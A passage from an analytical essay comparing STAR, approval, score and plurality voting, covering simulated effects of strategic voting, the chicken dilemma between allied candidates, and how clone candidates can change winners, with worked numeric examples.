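Approval voting's VSE ranged from 84.1 to 95.5 percent and was higher than STAR's only when all voters were strategic. Its VSE in that case must therefore be between 94.1 and 95.5 percent, within a point and a half of STAR's. A small gap makes sense because if strategic voters give every candidate either 5 or 0, the runoff can't change the result, so STAR and approval voting elect the same winner.

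The same reasoning applies to score voting. In the 2017 discussion, Parker Friedland asked why approval voting and three scales of score voting had different results when everyone was strategic, since a strategic voter's best ballot is the same under each. Friedland suspected random error. Quinn explained that voters were responding to polls based on sincere ballots, which give different results under each method. The differences were small enough to look like random error, which suggests that score voting performs about as well as approval voting when all voters are strategic.

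Score voting's advantage over approval voting should shrink as more voters stop using its finer scale. This undercuts the claim in Equal Vote's *Gaming the Vote* that score voting beats approval voting "by a lot" even if most voters are strategic.

Shentrup noticed another oddity in Quinn's graph. Approval voting did slightly better when half the voters were strategic than when all of them were. The two races described earlier suggest a reason. If about half of each group is strategic in the A–B–C race, B beats A by 78 approvals to 73. If half of each group is strategic in the J–K–L race and believes the false report about K and L, J still beats K by 62 to 52. In the first race, the strategic voters separate two candidates who would tie if everyone were sincere. In the second, the sincere voters still approve a good candidate whom the polls have missed and who would lose if everyone were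 strategic.

Shentrup has since cited the half-strategic results as the most realistic. In the Python developers' discussion *How to vote under STAR*, Shentrup argued that score voting performs about as well as STAR even if all score voters are strategic and all STAR voters are sincere. Another participant replied that Quinn had found STAR superior to score voting. Both can be right if strategic score voting is close to strategic approval voting. The gap in Shentrup's comparison is then two to four points, which is small compared with the lead of at least 22 points that either method has over plurality's worst result, 71.8 percent.

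### Results with more careful strategies

In the 2023 study, strategic STAR voters follow a better plan, exaggerating their scores without giving several viable candidates the same one. Wolk and colleagues found that voters who took account of the polls raised VSE under every method that gave them an incentive to do so, including approval voting and STAR. In the 2017 simulations, strategy made STAR's results worse. The two studies use closely related voter models, which suggests that the 2017 drop to 94.1 percent reflected the crude strategy more than any general weakness in STAR.

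The study's polls also gave voters better information than Quinn's earlier rule would have. The standard polling error was 5 percent of the electorate. Under Quinn's rule, if the candidates' support had a spread of 15 percentage points, the polling errors would have had the same spread. Wolk and colleagues report broadly similar results with perfectly accurate polls and with polls in which almost everyone named only a favourite. None of these variations makes someone a front-runner for reasons unrelated to voters' opinions, so the study doesn't answer Smith's objection.

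*Gaming the Vote* tests whether a method rewards individual voters for the behaviour that produces the method's best results. Approval voting does well because it rewards strategy and performs better when voters are strategic. According to the page, STAR also does well because it rewards sincerity and performs best when voters are sincere. Score voting does poorly because it rewards exaggeration, which makes its results worse. The verdict on STAR rests on the 2017 results. In the 2023 study, STAR slightly rewards attention to the polls and benefits from it, so it still passes the test, but by rewarding mild exaggeration. The verdict on score voting also depends on Quinn's voter model, as an independent simulation with a different result shows.

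That simulation, from the online essay *Should I vote for an independent candidate?*, covers 100,000 elections with 1,000 voters each, and a primary narrows seven candidates to four. Strategic voters find the top two candidates in the sincere election and widen the gap between them on their ballots. For score voting and STAR, the added gap is 75 percent of the scale. Approval and score voting both elected more satisfying winners when everyone was strategic, which surprised the author. STAR did about equally well either way.

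The essay explains STAR's stability by comparing its scoring round to the poll and its runoff to the strategic ballot, so sincere voters under STAR already get the benefit that strategy gives voters under the other methods. The author agrees with Quinn rather than Smith on whether strategy can help. But the essay's voters always know the true top two, a more generous assumption than Quinn's noisy polls or Smith's arbitrary choices. The result confirms that strategy helps when the polls are right, but the essay doesn't test how often they are.

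*A Satisficing Voter Model* uses a newer simulator, in which approval, score and STAR voting appear near-optimal when all voters are strategic and conditions are ideal. Its author adapted the strategies from Quinn's work, and warns that there may be errors and that the near-perfect results need more investigation to rule out a bug.

The result could also be correct, because the simulator spreads voters evenly over a symmetric space. In such a space, under the ordinary measure of distance, the candidate the majority prefers also has the highest total utility. Accurate polls and a vote between the top two should elect that candidate nearly every time. This makes the result believable for that model, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct, and real electorates are rarely so symmetrical.

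### Evidence that mixes different kinds of voters

John Huang's 2021 simulations of strategic voters use spatial models and two kinds of strategy. Technically Exists reports average VSEs of 85.8 percent for STAR, 77.2 percent for approval voting and 51.5 percent for plurality. Smith//Score, which uses head-to-head comparisons first and scores second, was the best method at 87.0 percent. Huang recommended STAR or a Condorcet method.

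In Huang's results, the gap between STAR and approval voting is almost nine points, much wider than in Quinn's half-strategic and all-strategic results. However, each of Huang's figures is an average over several scenarios, so it doesn't isolate the effect of strategy. Spatial models also favour methods that compare candidates head to head.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) simulates 2.5 million decisions by electorates with a mix of voter types, including sincere voters, lazy voters, voters who used rules of thumb or trial and error, and voters who coordinated their strategy. After several polls and a vote, participants could keep changing their ballots. On a scale where 0 is a voter's least preferred option and 100 percent is the favourite, average satisfaction was about 67 percent under approval voting, score voting,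 instant-runoff voting and plurality alike. Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones, and the distribution of preferences affected most results more than the type of voter did.

These percentages are not VSE figures, because they have no benchmark for a random or best possible winner. They also average over very different decisions, which may hide differences between methods. The study did not include STAR. Still, it gives some reason to think that repeated polling and adjustment can bring quite different methods to similar results.

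In Smith's simulations, score voting followed by a separate runoff did better than plain score voting only when more than about 75 percent of voters were strategic, and even when all of them were, it did only a little better. Voters facing just two candidates have no reason to misrepresent their preference, so the runoff can correct some of the exaggeration in the first round. Based on poll data, Smith doubted that real electorates contain that many strategic voters.

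STAR's runoff reuses the original ballots, including any exaggerated scores, so Smith expects STAR to do worse than the two-round version when voters are strategic. If so, STAR would overtake score voting in Smith's model only when more than 75 percent of voters were strategic, if at all. In Quinn's model, STAR does better than score voting even when everyone is sincere.

### When only one side is strategic

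Most of the results so far are for electorates in which strategic voters are spread evenly among the candidates' supporters. In Smith's simulations, each voter had the same chance of being strategic. Quinn also wanted to know what happens when one candidate's supporters are more strategic than another's.

In the A–B–C race, suppose A's 45 supporters lower B's score from 3 to 0, while B's 55 supporters vote sincerely. For approval voting, "sincere" again means approving above-average candidates.

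| Who is strategic | Score totals | STAR runoff | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B 410, A 390 | B 55, A 45 | A 100, B 100 |
| Only A's supporters | A 390, B 275 | B 55, A 45 | A 100, B 55 |
| Both sides | B 275, A 225 | B 55, A 45 | B 55, A 45 |

When only A's supporters are strategic, score voting elects A by 390 to 275, although B would give voters more satisfaction. Approval voting also elects A, by 100 to 55, because A's 45 supporters approve only A while the other 55 voters approve both candidates. STAR still elects B, because A's supporters can lower B's score but each has only one vote in the runoff.

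Under score voting, A wins if just seven of A's 45 supporters defect. B leads by 20 points on sincere ballots, and each A supporter who lowers B's score from 3 to 0 cuts that lead by three. If all 45 do this, B can win only if at least 39 of B's 55 supporters also lower A's score from 3 to 0.

The protection works only if both candidates reach the runoff, as Smith points out. Suppose B's 55 supporters score C 1 instead of 0, and A's 45 supporters give C 5 and B 0. The totals are then 390 for A, 280 for C and 275 for B. B misses the runoff, and A beats C by 55 to 0, with the other 45 ballots counting as no preference. This plan is reckless because A's supporters give up any say between A and C, the candidate they like least. If 28 of B's supporters preferred C to A, C would win.

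One-sided strategy doesn't always lower satisfaction. If B's supporters have the mild utilities described earlier and A's supporters have the strong ones, A has the higher total utility. The 45 strategic voters then elect the best candidate, a result that STAR's runoff prevents. People who care more may well put more effort into strategy. If so, one-sided strategy would do less damage than it appears to when scores are treated as utilities.

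STAR's lowest result, 90.9 percent, came in Quinn's one-sided scenario, where the runner-up's supporters vote strategically and the leader's vote sincerely. This shows that the runoff doesn't block every such use of strategy, but the result is still higher than plurality's best, 86.0 percent.

In documentation published by the Center for Election Science, Quinn considers it unlikely that only one side would vote strategically, because the leader's supporters would probably retaliate if they saw the other side organising. The scenario still matters, because the more the runner-up's supporters believe they could win this way, the more likely they are to try.

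Smith wrote in 2018 that about 20 years of looking had produced no evidence that one side's voters exaggerate more than the other's in real elections. Smith accepts that score voting is comparatively vulnerable to this one-sided strategy and "could be in trouble" if it occurs, and that the runoff might then make STAR the better method in practice. Whether the runoff is worth having therefore depends partly on whether one-sided strategy occurs.

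## Clone candidates under approval and score voting

Voters can change a result by voting strategically, and parties and candidates can change it by adding names to the ballot or removing them. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Together they won nearly 60 percent of the vote, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues use this case in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* to ask how a voting method can keep similar candidates from spoiling each other's chances.

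The economist Nicolaus Tideman deliberately exploited the same weakness when he was 12. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), he recalls running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominating her best friend, Charlotte, as well. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

### What counts as a clone

Tideman's definition uses rankings. Two or more candidates, but not the whole field, form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone outside the set level with a member of it or between two members. A voting method is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot never changes either of two things:

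1. whether some member of the set wins;
2. whether any particular candidate outside the set wins.

Plurality voting fails independence of clones. If Michelle's and Charlotte's voters all ranked the other girl second, the two were clones, and Michelle would have beaten Tideman by 23 votes to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

Rated ballots need a stricter definition of clones, because a ranking shows only order. A voter who scores A 5, A2 1 and C 0 has placed A and A2 next to each other but much prefers A. For approval and score voting, it therefore helps to separate exact clones, which have the same utility for every voter, from near-clones, which are next to each other in every voter's order but differ slightly in utility. Tideman calls exact clones "perfect clones" and expects anyone who approves one to approve them all. Approval voting is then independent of perfect clones, apart from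 ties, but it isn't independent of clones in general. For example, if every pupil had approved only a first choice, Tideman would still have won with the same 13 votes.

### If nobody changes a ballot

Under approval and score voting, a candidate's total depends only on the marks voters give that candidate. Suppose voters leave their existing marks alone and give an exact clone the same marks as the original. The clone then gets the same total as the original, and no other total moves. In the A–B–C race, adding A2 as an exact clone of A gives B 410 points and A and A2 390 each, so B still wins. Under plurality, A's 45 votes would have split between the two. (STAR has a complication of its own, since two clones can take both places in the runoff.)

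Ties are the one exception. Suppose 50 voters approve only A and 50 approve only B. Adding an exact clone of A creates a three-way tie, and breaking it by drawing a candidate at random raises the chance that A or its clone wins from a half to two-thirds. Tideman's remedy is to draw voters instead. The first voter drawn who approves some but not all of the tied candidates eliminates the ones they didn't approve, which brings the chance back to a half.

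A near-clone can't make its camp lose, because it takes no points from the original, but it can win an election the original would have lost. If 21 of B's 55 supporters give A2 a 4 instead of a 3, A2 finishes with 411 points and beats B. Strictly, this breaks Tideman's first condition, because B would win without A2. But it's hard to call that a fault, since A2 wins only by being better liked than A.

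Wolk and colleagues describe a related guarantee under approval, score and STAR voting. If a party with 51 percent of the voters runs several candidates against a single opponent, its supporters can give all of them full support and be sure that one of them wins, even without knowing who the front-runners are. Plurality voting doesn't offer this guarantee because each supporter can back only one of the party's candidates. Under instant-runoff voting, a majority is just as safe if it ranks all its own candidates above the opponent, because votes for eliminated candidates pass to their remaining allies. The guarantee is only that the majority has a winning way to vote, and its members may still choose to vote differently.

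### When voters judge candidates against the field

Sincere voters may well change their marks when a new name appears. The above-average rule for approval voting compares each candidate with the rest of the field, so a clone can move the line. Without clones, all 100 voters in the A–B–C race approve both A and B, who tie. If the scores are utilities, an exact clone of A has this effect:

| Voters | Utilities: A, A2, B, C | Average before | Average after | Approve |
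|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 3, 3, 5, 0 | 2.67 | 2.75 | A, A2 and B |
| 45 | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 2.67 | 3.25 | A and A2 |

The 45 A supporters rate B at 3. Adding A2 raises their average rating above 3, so they stop approving B. The B supporters' average stays below 3, so they still approve A and now also approve A2. A and A2 each get 100 approvals to B's 55, although no voter's opinion of any candidate has changed.

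One clone is enough for A's camp to win, and further clones don't change the result. With k copies of A in the race, an A supporter's average rating is (5k + 3) ÷ (k + 2), which exceeds 3, their rating of B, once k reaches 2, so they stop approving B. A B supporter's average is (3k + 5) ÷ (k + 2), which is below 3 for every k, so they keep approving A. B's camp can defend itself only by running a clone of its own. With two As and two Bs, everyone's average is 3.2, all voters approve only their own camp, and B wins 55 to 45.

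This happens because the rule treats every candidate as equally likely to win. Adding a clone of A raises the assumed chance that A or the clone wins from a third to a half, so A's supporters expect a better winner and become choosier. Voters who estimate the candidates' chances from polls don't make this mistake. If A and B each have a 50 percent chance, an exact clone of A splits A's chance into two of 25 percent. The expected utility of the winner stays the same, so voters don't change how they vote on the original candidates.

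Clones can still change the result under a different rule for sincere approval. With Wolk and colleagues' stricter 40 percent cutoff, every voter approves only a favourite, and B wins with or without A2. But adding two more clones of C, whom everyone scores 0, lowers each voter's cutoff from 3.6 to 2.96. All 100 voters then approve both A and B, so B ties with A instead of winning.

Exact clones don't change normalised scores, because each voter's scale depends only on their best and worst candidates, and copying a candidate changes neither. B still wins the A–B–C race by 410 to 390, however many copies of A, B or C run.

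Near-clones, however, can change the winner, because one of them can become some voters' new worst candidate. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, and B wins by 275 points to 225 on normalised ballots. A's camp then nominates A2, whom everyone likes a little less than A. B's 55 supporters each have utilities of 100 for B, 60 for A and 50 for A2, so they now give 0 to A2 and raise A's score from 0 to 5 × (60 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 1. A's supporters still like B least, so they still give B 0. A now wins with 225 + 55 = 280 points to B's 275.

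B's camp can again respond by nominating an equally weak ally of its own, and B then wins by 320 to 280. If C had been in the race from the start, A2 would have had no effect, because C would already have been at the bottom of every voter's scale.

Quinn concedes that normalising lets a losing candidate change the winner under score voting, but considers this hard to engineer in real elections and worries more about some voters using their ballots more forcefully than others. This view seems right for a crowded field but less convincing for a two-candidate race, where a camp needs only one slightly weaker ally who is willing to stand to change the result. Voters who score against a fixed scale of their own, as Hillinger recommends, avoid this problem in either case.

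### Two allies and a common opponent

Independence of clones concerns whether a camp wins. As Berker and colleagues point out, it does not determine which member of the camp wins, and the members care a great deal about that.

*The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) describes a problem for two candidates who appeal to the same voters. Nagel argues that both do best if all of those voters approve both of them, but the most either can then be sure of is a tie. Each therefore has a reason to ask some supporters to approve nobody else. If both succeed, a third candidate with fewer supporters can beat them, and retaliation can continue until approval voting has turned into plurality voting. Nagel named the problem after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in 1800, when each presidential elector cast two equal votes and both men drew on the same electors.

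The history fits the argument only loosely. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* notes that electors could vote for no more than two people, although that limit would rarely have mattered. In a reply to Nagel, Warren D. Smith and Tom Smith (unrelated) point out that retaliation did not defeat Jefferson and Burr in 1800. They still accept that Nagel has found a real weakness, and they name Portugal's 1986 election as one that the dilemma could plausibly have spoiled under approval voting.

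Game theorists call this kind of contest chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Electowiki's *Chicken dilemma* gives an example in which each group of voters values its own candidate at 10, the ally at 8 and the common opponent at 0. If both groups support the ally, each candidate wins half the time and each group averages 9. If only one group withholds support, it gets 10 and the other gets 8. If both withhold support, both get 0.

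With these payoffs, if the other group withholds with probability q, supporting the ally brings 9 − q on average and withholding brings 10 − 10q. Withholding is therefore better only if q is below 1/9. If both groups withhold with that probability, the opponent wins one election in 81. If the ally's utility were 5, the break-even probability would be 1/3 and the opponent would win one election in nine. In general, the break-even probability is (10 − s) ÷ (10 + s), where s is the ally's utility. It is zero for exact clones, so their supporters face no dilemma, and the opponent's chance of winning grows as the two candidates become less alike.

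### The dilemma under each method

Suppose 34 voters like A best and A2 nearly as much, 25 like A2 best and A nearly as much, and 41 support only C. Each of the first two groups can support its second choice with an approval or four stars, or withhold support by giving it no approval or one star.

| Who withholds | Approval | Score | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A and A2 tie, 59 each | A beats A2, 270–261 | A beats A2, 34–25 |
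| A's group | A beats C, 59–41 | A beats C, 270–205 | A beats C, 59–41 |
| A2's group | A2 beats C, 59–41 | A2 beats C, 261–205 | A2 beats C, 59–41 |
| Both groups | C beats A, 41–34 | C beats A, 205–195 | A beats C, 59–41 |

In the bottom row, C wins under approval and score voting, although 59 of the 100 voters prefer either ally to C. C also has the highest total under STAR, but A comes second and wins the runoff, where the single star that each of A2's supporters gives A counts as a full vote.

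In the third row, all three methods give the same result. If A's supporters also support A2 but A2's supporters don't support A, A2 wins despite having the smaller group. STAR makes this harder. Under approval voting, one A2 supporter who withholds approval from A is enough to break the tie. Under score voting, it takes four of the 25 withholding support, because A2 trails by only nine points. Under STAR, A would beat A2 in a runoff, so A2's supporters have to keep A out of it by pushing A's total below C's 205 points, which takes 22 of them.

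STAR also gives A's group a safe reply. If its members give A2 one star, A2 can't reach the runoff, and A beats C as long as A2's supporters give A at least one star. If A2's supporters give A a 0, their ballots count as "no preference" in the runoff, and C beats A by 41 to 34. So Quinn slightly overstates the case in writing that the runoff resolves the dilemma. In Quinn's own example, allied groups of 25 and 30 percent face an opponent with 45 percent, and the smaller group can still elect its candidate if it alone cuts the ally to one star.

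Score voting offers a different, partial protection. Smith and Smith suggest scoring one's favourite 99 and the ally 97, which records a preference with almost no harm to the pair. In the 34–25–41 race, both groups could cut the ally to two stars and A would still beat C by 220 to 205. Approval voters cannot give an intermediate score. The protection depends on restraint, however, and a group that expects a close race between the allies has the usual reason to score the other ally 0. That one-sided strategy defeated B in the A–B–C race.

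Polls can cause the crash even if nobody campaigns for withholding approval. If approval voters follow Laslier's leader rule and a poll shows C first and A second, all 59 allied voters approve both A and A2, which puts those two on top in the next poll. The allied voters then approve only their own favourites, and C leads again, so the election result depends on which poll came out last. Under the expected-winner rule, an A supporter with utilities of 10 for A, 8 for A2 and 0 for C approves A2 whenever C's chance of winning is more than a quarter of A's. This makes a crash unlikely unless voters wrongly believe C is weak.

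In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections with 99 voters in a spatial model with four issues. With three candidates, under both approval and score voting, some group could have replaced the sincere winner with someone its members preferred in 37.4 percent of elections, just by giving that winner the lowest rating. The figure was 14.8 percent under minimax, a Condorcet method, and zero under plurality and instant-runoff voting. With six candidates, it rose to 81 percent under approval voting and 87 percent under score voting. These figures cover every kind of rival, not just allies. They also assume that the whole group takes part and nobody retaliates, so they show how often a group would have an incentive to try the strategy, not how often it would succeed.

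*One Person Many Votes* (2008) models large elections in which a majority is divided, partly because some of its members have opposite preferences. If not too many do, approval voting in this model produces the result the majority would have reached with full information and perfect coordination, unlike plurality and two-round elections.

Nagel drew the opposite lesson and urged researchers to pay more attention to instant-runoff voting. Smith and Smith object that instant-runoff voting has its own problem, favourite betrayal. They argue that it would have caused trouble in three elections (France in 2007, Peru in 2006 and Chile in 1970), compared with one for approval voting, in Portugal. They admit that four elections are too few to settle the matter.

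### Candidates who enter or leave to change the result

Green-Armytage also measured strategy by candidates. In this simulation, voters vote sincerely. Candidates, like voters, have positions on the issues, and they prefer rivals whose positions are close to their own. Some candidates start in the race and others start outside it. The simulation checks whether any one candidate could get a result they like better by dropping out, or by entering and losing.

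| Method | Could gain by leaving, 3 running | Could gain by leaving, 9 running | Could gain by entering, 2 running and 9 waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 9.1% | 43.4% | 0.9% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 1.5% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Minimax | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Borda count | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.6% |

Under plurality, similar candidates split the vote, which gives them an incentive to withdraw. The Borda count gives them an incentive to enter, because a weaker ally ranked just below a candidate adds to that candidate's points. *Strategic voting and nomination* (Green-Armytage 2011), an earlier version of the study, modeled groups of candidates acting together. With 11 candidates, a group could gain by withdrawing in 79 percent of elections under plurality and 3.1 percent under minimax.

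Neither version has any figures for approval or score voting. Green-Armytage left both methods out of these simulations and rated them "minimal" for both entry and exit, reasoning that if voters rate every potential candidate in advance, one candidate's entry or exit can't change another's score. This fixed-ballot argument is correct under its own assumption. But the same study's analysis of strategic voting has sincere approval voters approve above-average candidates and sincere score voters normalise their scores, and both of these depend on who is running.

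The random society shows how much the results depend on this assumption. With only two candidates, approval and normalised score voting are both equivalent to majority voting. If a third, unrelated candidate enters and loses, the result between the first two in a large electorate is reversed in about 11.4 percent of elections under approval voting with the above-average rule, the same as under plurality, and in about 8.3 percent under score voting with fractional scores. These figures follow from the correlation between the first two candidates' margins with and without the third, which is 0.82 for approval voting and plurality and 0.89 for score voting.

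If voters had rated all three candidates in advance and kept to those ratings, the approval and score figures would both be zero. These figures are probably far too high for real elections, because margins in the random society are so thin that small ballot changes can reverse them. In Green-Armytage's spatial model, a single potential entrant had a reason to join a two-candidate plurality race in only 0.1 percent of elections.

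## Does STAR become score voting when clones run?

If voters keep their marks the same, adding an exact clone doesn't change which camp wins under approval or score voting, apart from ties. It can under STAR, because one camp can take both places in the runoff. In *Four Levels of Voting Methods*, the blogger hiveism imagines a candidate A whose twin sister also runs. If the twins have the two highest totals, the runoff is only between them, "effectively turning it into plain score voting".

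In July 2018, on the talk page of Wikipedia's STAR voting article, Markus Schulze, the inventor of a well-known ranked voting method, described how clones can change the winner under STAR. In his example, candidate A has a higher total score than B, but B wins head to head, so STAR elects B. If two clones who both outscore B replace A, they take both places in the runoff, and B is eliminated although B would have beaten either of them.

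The Sightline Institute's *Glossary of executive officer voting systems* (2017) nevertheless lists STAR, under its earlier name of Score Runoff, as resistant to clones. STAR generally passes the glossary's test, which is whether voters can support two similar candidates without helping a different one win. Schulze's clones give their camp a win it would not otherwise have had, rather than splitting its support. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* calls this effect teaming.

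### Three conditions

A clone turns a STAR result into the score result only if all of these are true:

1. The candidate with the highest total would lose the runoff to a rival with the second-highest. Otherwise STAR and score voting elect the same person anyway.
2. The leader's clone has a higher total than that rival.
3. Voters don't change their other scores in response to the clone.

Suppose 55 voters score B 5, A 3 and C 0, while 45 score A 5, B 0 and C 0. Score voting elects A by 390 points to 275, but STAR elects B, who wins the runoff 55 to 45. Now suppose A's party also nominates A2, who gets a 4 from each of A's 45 supporters and a 3 from each of B's 55.

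| Candidate | Score from 55 voters | Score from 45 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 390 |
| A2 | 3 | 4 | 345 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 275 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and A2 are now the finalists. The 55 voters who prefer B scored A and A2 equally, so their ballots count as "no preference" in the runoff, and A wins 45 to 0. Score voting also elects A.

A2 can keep B out of the runoff without being as popular as A. A averages 3.9 points per voter, but A2 only has to beat B's average of 2.75. If the 45 gave A2 only 2 points, A2 would average 2.55, and B would reach the runoff and win.

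Cloning anyone but A has no effect here. If B's party adds B2, whom the 55 rate at 4 and the 45 at 0, B2 gets 220 points and the finalists are still A and B. An exact clone of B would tie with B for second place, and whichever of them advanced would beat A. B's party therefore can't counter A2 by running a clone. A clone of a candidate outside the top two can matter only if it outscores the runner-up, and a close copy can do that only if the original nearly reached the runoff.

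Nor can a clone make its own camp lose while the other scores stay fixed. Suppose A would have won the runoff against B without a clone. After A2 enters, the finalists are A and A2, A and B, or A2 and B. A's camp wins in the first case because it holds both places. In the other two it wins because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers A2 to B. (Rounding can upset this slightly if it puts A2 level with B on some ballots.)

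The candidate who keeps B out doesn't have to be a clone at all. In an example from Smith's critique of STAR, nine voters score five candidates:

| Voters | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 25 | 24 | 20 | 22 |

A beats B in the runoff by 6 to 3. If officials disqualify B and recount, A faces C and loses by 6 to 3. B protected A by keeping C out of the runoff, even though B is not a strict clone of A. Three voters put E between them. Any candidate can protect the leader this way by outscoring a rival who would beat the leader in the runoff and then losing to the leader. Nominating a clone is the easiest way for a party to arrange this.

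### Score between camps, majority within the winning camp

Even when all three conditions hold, STAR differs from score voting because the score totals decide which camp wins, but the runoff decides which candidate from that camp is elected.

Suppose B's 55 supporters like A2 slightly better than A and score A2 4 and A 3, while the other 45 voters score A 5 and A2 3. The totals are 390 for A, 355 for A2 and 275 for B. Score voting elects A. Under STAR, A and A2 advance to the runoff, where B's supporters elect A2 by 55 to 45.

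hiveism's claim is therefore right about the contest between camps, if the conditions hold, but too broad as a description of the whole method. With exact clones the difference disappears, since nobody has a preference between the two.

### How the majority can respond

The third condition is the least likely to hold, because B's supporters can see A2 on the ballot and can lower their scores in response. If all 55 cut both A and A2 to one star, A's total falls to 280 and A2's to 235, while B stays on 275. B then reaches the runoff and beats A by 55 to 45.

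The same cut would fail under plain score voting, where A would still lead B by 280 to 275. B's supporters would have to give A 0 stars, which would lower A's total to 225. The cut to one star also fails under STAR if A2 is an exact clone of A, because A and A2 then both have 280 points and B misses the runoff.

B's supporters don't all need to take part, and under STAR they need to lower only one of the twins. The table shows how many of the 55 must cut a candidate's score from 3 for B to win:

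| Method and field | Candidate to cut | Cutting to 1 star | Cutting to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, near-clone A2 | A2 | 35 voters | 24 voters |
| STAR, exact clone A2 | Either twin, but the same one | Not possible | 39 voters |
| Score voting, no clone | A | Not possible | 39 voters |

If 35 voters cut A2 to one star, A2 and B tie on 275 points, and B takes the runoff place under the official rules because more voters prefer B to A2. Against an exact clone, B's supporters need as many defectors as under score voting, because they must again bring one candidate's total from 390 to below B's 275. They also have to agree on which clone to cut. If 27 of them cut A to 0 and the other 28 cut A2 to 0, the clones finish on 309 and 306, and B misses the runoff. B's supporters can avoid having to coordinate by cutting both to 0.

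Cutting A to one star instead of zero also keeps a full vote for A over C in the runoff. This makes no difference here because C has no points, but it would matter if C were a serious contender.

These thresholds depend on the size of the majority. If B's supporters are more than five-ninths of the voters, or about 55.6 percent, they can give one star to each of two exact clones and B will still win. With 56 supporters in 100, B would have 280 points and each twin 276, so B would also win under plain score voting. Electowiki's article on STAR voting describes a ballot that works for any majority. Its members give their own candidates the maximum and give 0 to all their opponents except one. At least one of their candidates must then reach the runoff, and one of them will win. In the example, the 55 could score B 5, A 3, and both A2 and C 0.

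A's 45 supporters can easily counter the one-star defence by giving A2 a 5 instead of a 4, which makes A and A2 exact clones on their ballots. They lose their say between the two, but they hardly mind which one wins. The defence therefore works only against opponents who record their small preferences honestly.

### When a camp spreads its stars too thinly

Extra candidates may also hurt their own side if voters change their scores. In December 2018, Tom Ruen pointed out on a Wikipedia discussion page that STAR uses the same scores to choose the finalists and to decide the runoff. Suppose Democrats have 55 percent of the voters and run five candidates, and each Democratic voter uses all the scores from 1 to 5 to keep a say in every possible runoff. The average Democratic candidate gets 3 points from 55 percent of voters, or 1.65 per voter. If Republican voters give their party's two candidates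 5 and 4, the average Republican candidate gets 4.5 points from 45 percent of voters, or 2.03 per voter. Both Republicans could reach the runoff, although most voters prefer any of the Democrats.

This happens only if Democratic voters split almost evenly over their own candidates. If they all had the same favourite, that candidate would average 2.75 and go on to win. They could also prevent the problem by giving their five candidates more than about 3.7 stars on average. But the example shows that running more candidates is safe only if supporters keep their scores high. Supporters of a party with two candidates can do that easily, since scores of 5 and 4 are enough to separate them.

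### What the clone does to satisfaction

Whether A2's entry helps or hurts voters depends on why the 45 voters scored B 0. Suppose first that all voters scored the candidates at their true utilities. Average satisfaction is then 3.9 with A and 2.75 with B. STAR elects B without the clone, so the clone's entry raises average satisfaction by 1.15 points.

If the 45 were exaggerating and would have rated B at 3 on sincere ballots, as in the earlier A–B–C race, B's average satisfaction is 4.1 and A's is still 3.9. Without the clone, STAR's runoff protected voters from this one-sided strategy by electing B. The clone removes that protection, which lowers average satisfaction by 0.2 points.

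The ballots are identical in both cases, so no counting rule can distinguish them. Electing A is wrong if the 45 are exaggerating, and electing B is wrong if they are sincere. With these numbers, A is the better bet unless exaggeration is at least 85 percent likely, because the possible gain from electing A is nearly six times the possible loss. Moderate exaggeration wouldn't change which candidate is better. If the 45 truly rated B at 2 and wrote 0, B's true average would be 3.65, still below A's.

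That calculation treats the voters' behaviour as fixed, but a rule that rewards exaggeration may encourage more of it. In the A–B–C race, A's camp succeeds under STAR only if it both runs a clone and exaggerates. If it runs a clone but votes sincerely, B outscores both twins and wins the runoff, and exaggeration without a clone fails as before. With an exact clone, only seven of the camp's 45 members need to lower B from 3 to 0, the same number as under score voting. With the near-clone A2, 22 members need to do so.

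A clone doesn't necessarily improve the result when voters score sincerely, either, because normalising the scores hides differences in how strongly voters feel. In the earlier D–E–F race, the runoff elected D, the best candidate. An exact clone of E would take D's place in the runoff and lower the efficiency of the result from 100 to 89 percent.

### Would parties run candidates in pairs?

If ballots stay fixed, a second candidate can help a party but can't hurt it, so a party that doesn't know whether it needs one has reason to run one. This incentive is stronger than under score voting. It is more limited than under the Borda count, because the leader and one copy fill both runoff places and further copies add nothing. *Cloning in Elections* treats cloning as manipulation and studies how to find the lowest-cost way to succeed when each clone has a cost.

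STAR's supporters already encourage voters to support more than one candidate. In the 2014 discussion that Shentrup opened, Mark Frohnmayer, one of STAR's inventors, suggested telling sceptical voters that they are at "a significant advantage if you support at least two candidates". In an example on the campaign site STAR Voting, a voter scores Carmen and David equally and both reach the runoff. The voter has no say between them but is happy with either. This is sound advice for voters, and a party can apply the same reasoning by nominating two candidates.

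A party gains nothing from a clone if it would win the runoff anyway, and it can't fill both runoff places if it trails on score. The strategy therefore suits only a party that leads on score but expects to lose the runoff, which usually means that it has a committed minority and is tolerable to everyone else. The party must also find a second candidate whom its opponents like almost as much as the first. A loyal but obscure deputy might get 0 from voters who have never heard of them. In the example, if the 55 voters rated A2 at 1 instead of 3, A2 would have 235 points and B would win.

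The two candidates are also rivals. Each wants to win the runoff, and each may ask supporters to give the other fewer stars, as in the chicken dilemma. If the 45 gave A2 two stars instead of four, the party would lose the runoff place it had nominated A2 to fill. Running A2 also makes A less secure, because opponents whose own candidate misses the runoff can still choose A2 over A. An ambitious front-runner may therefore resist a plan that is good for the party.

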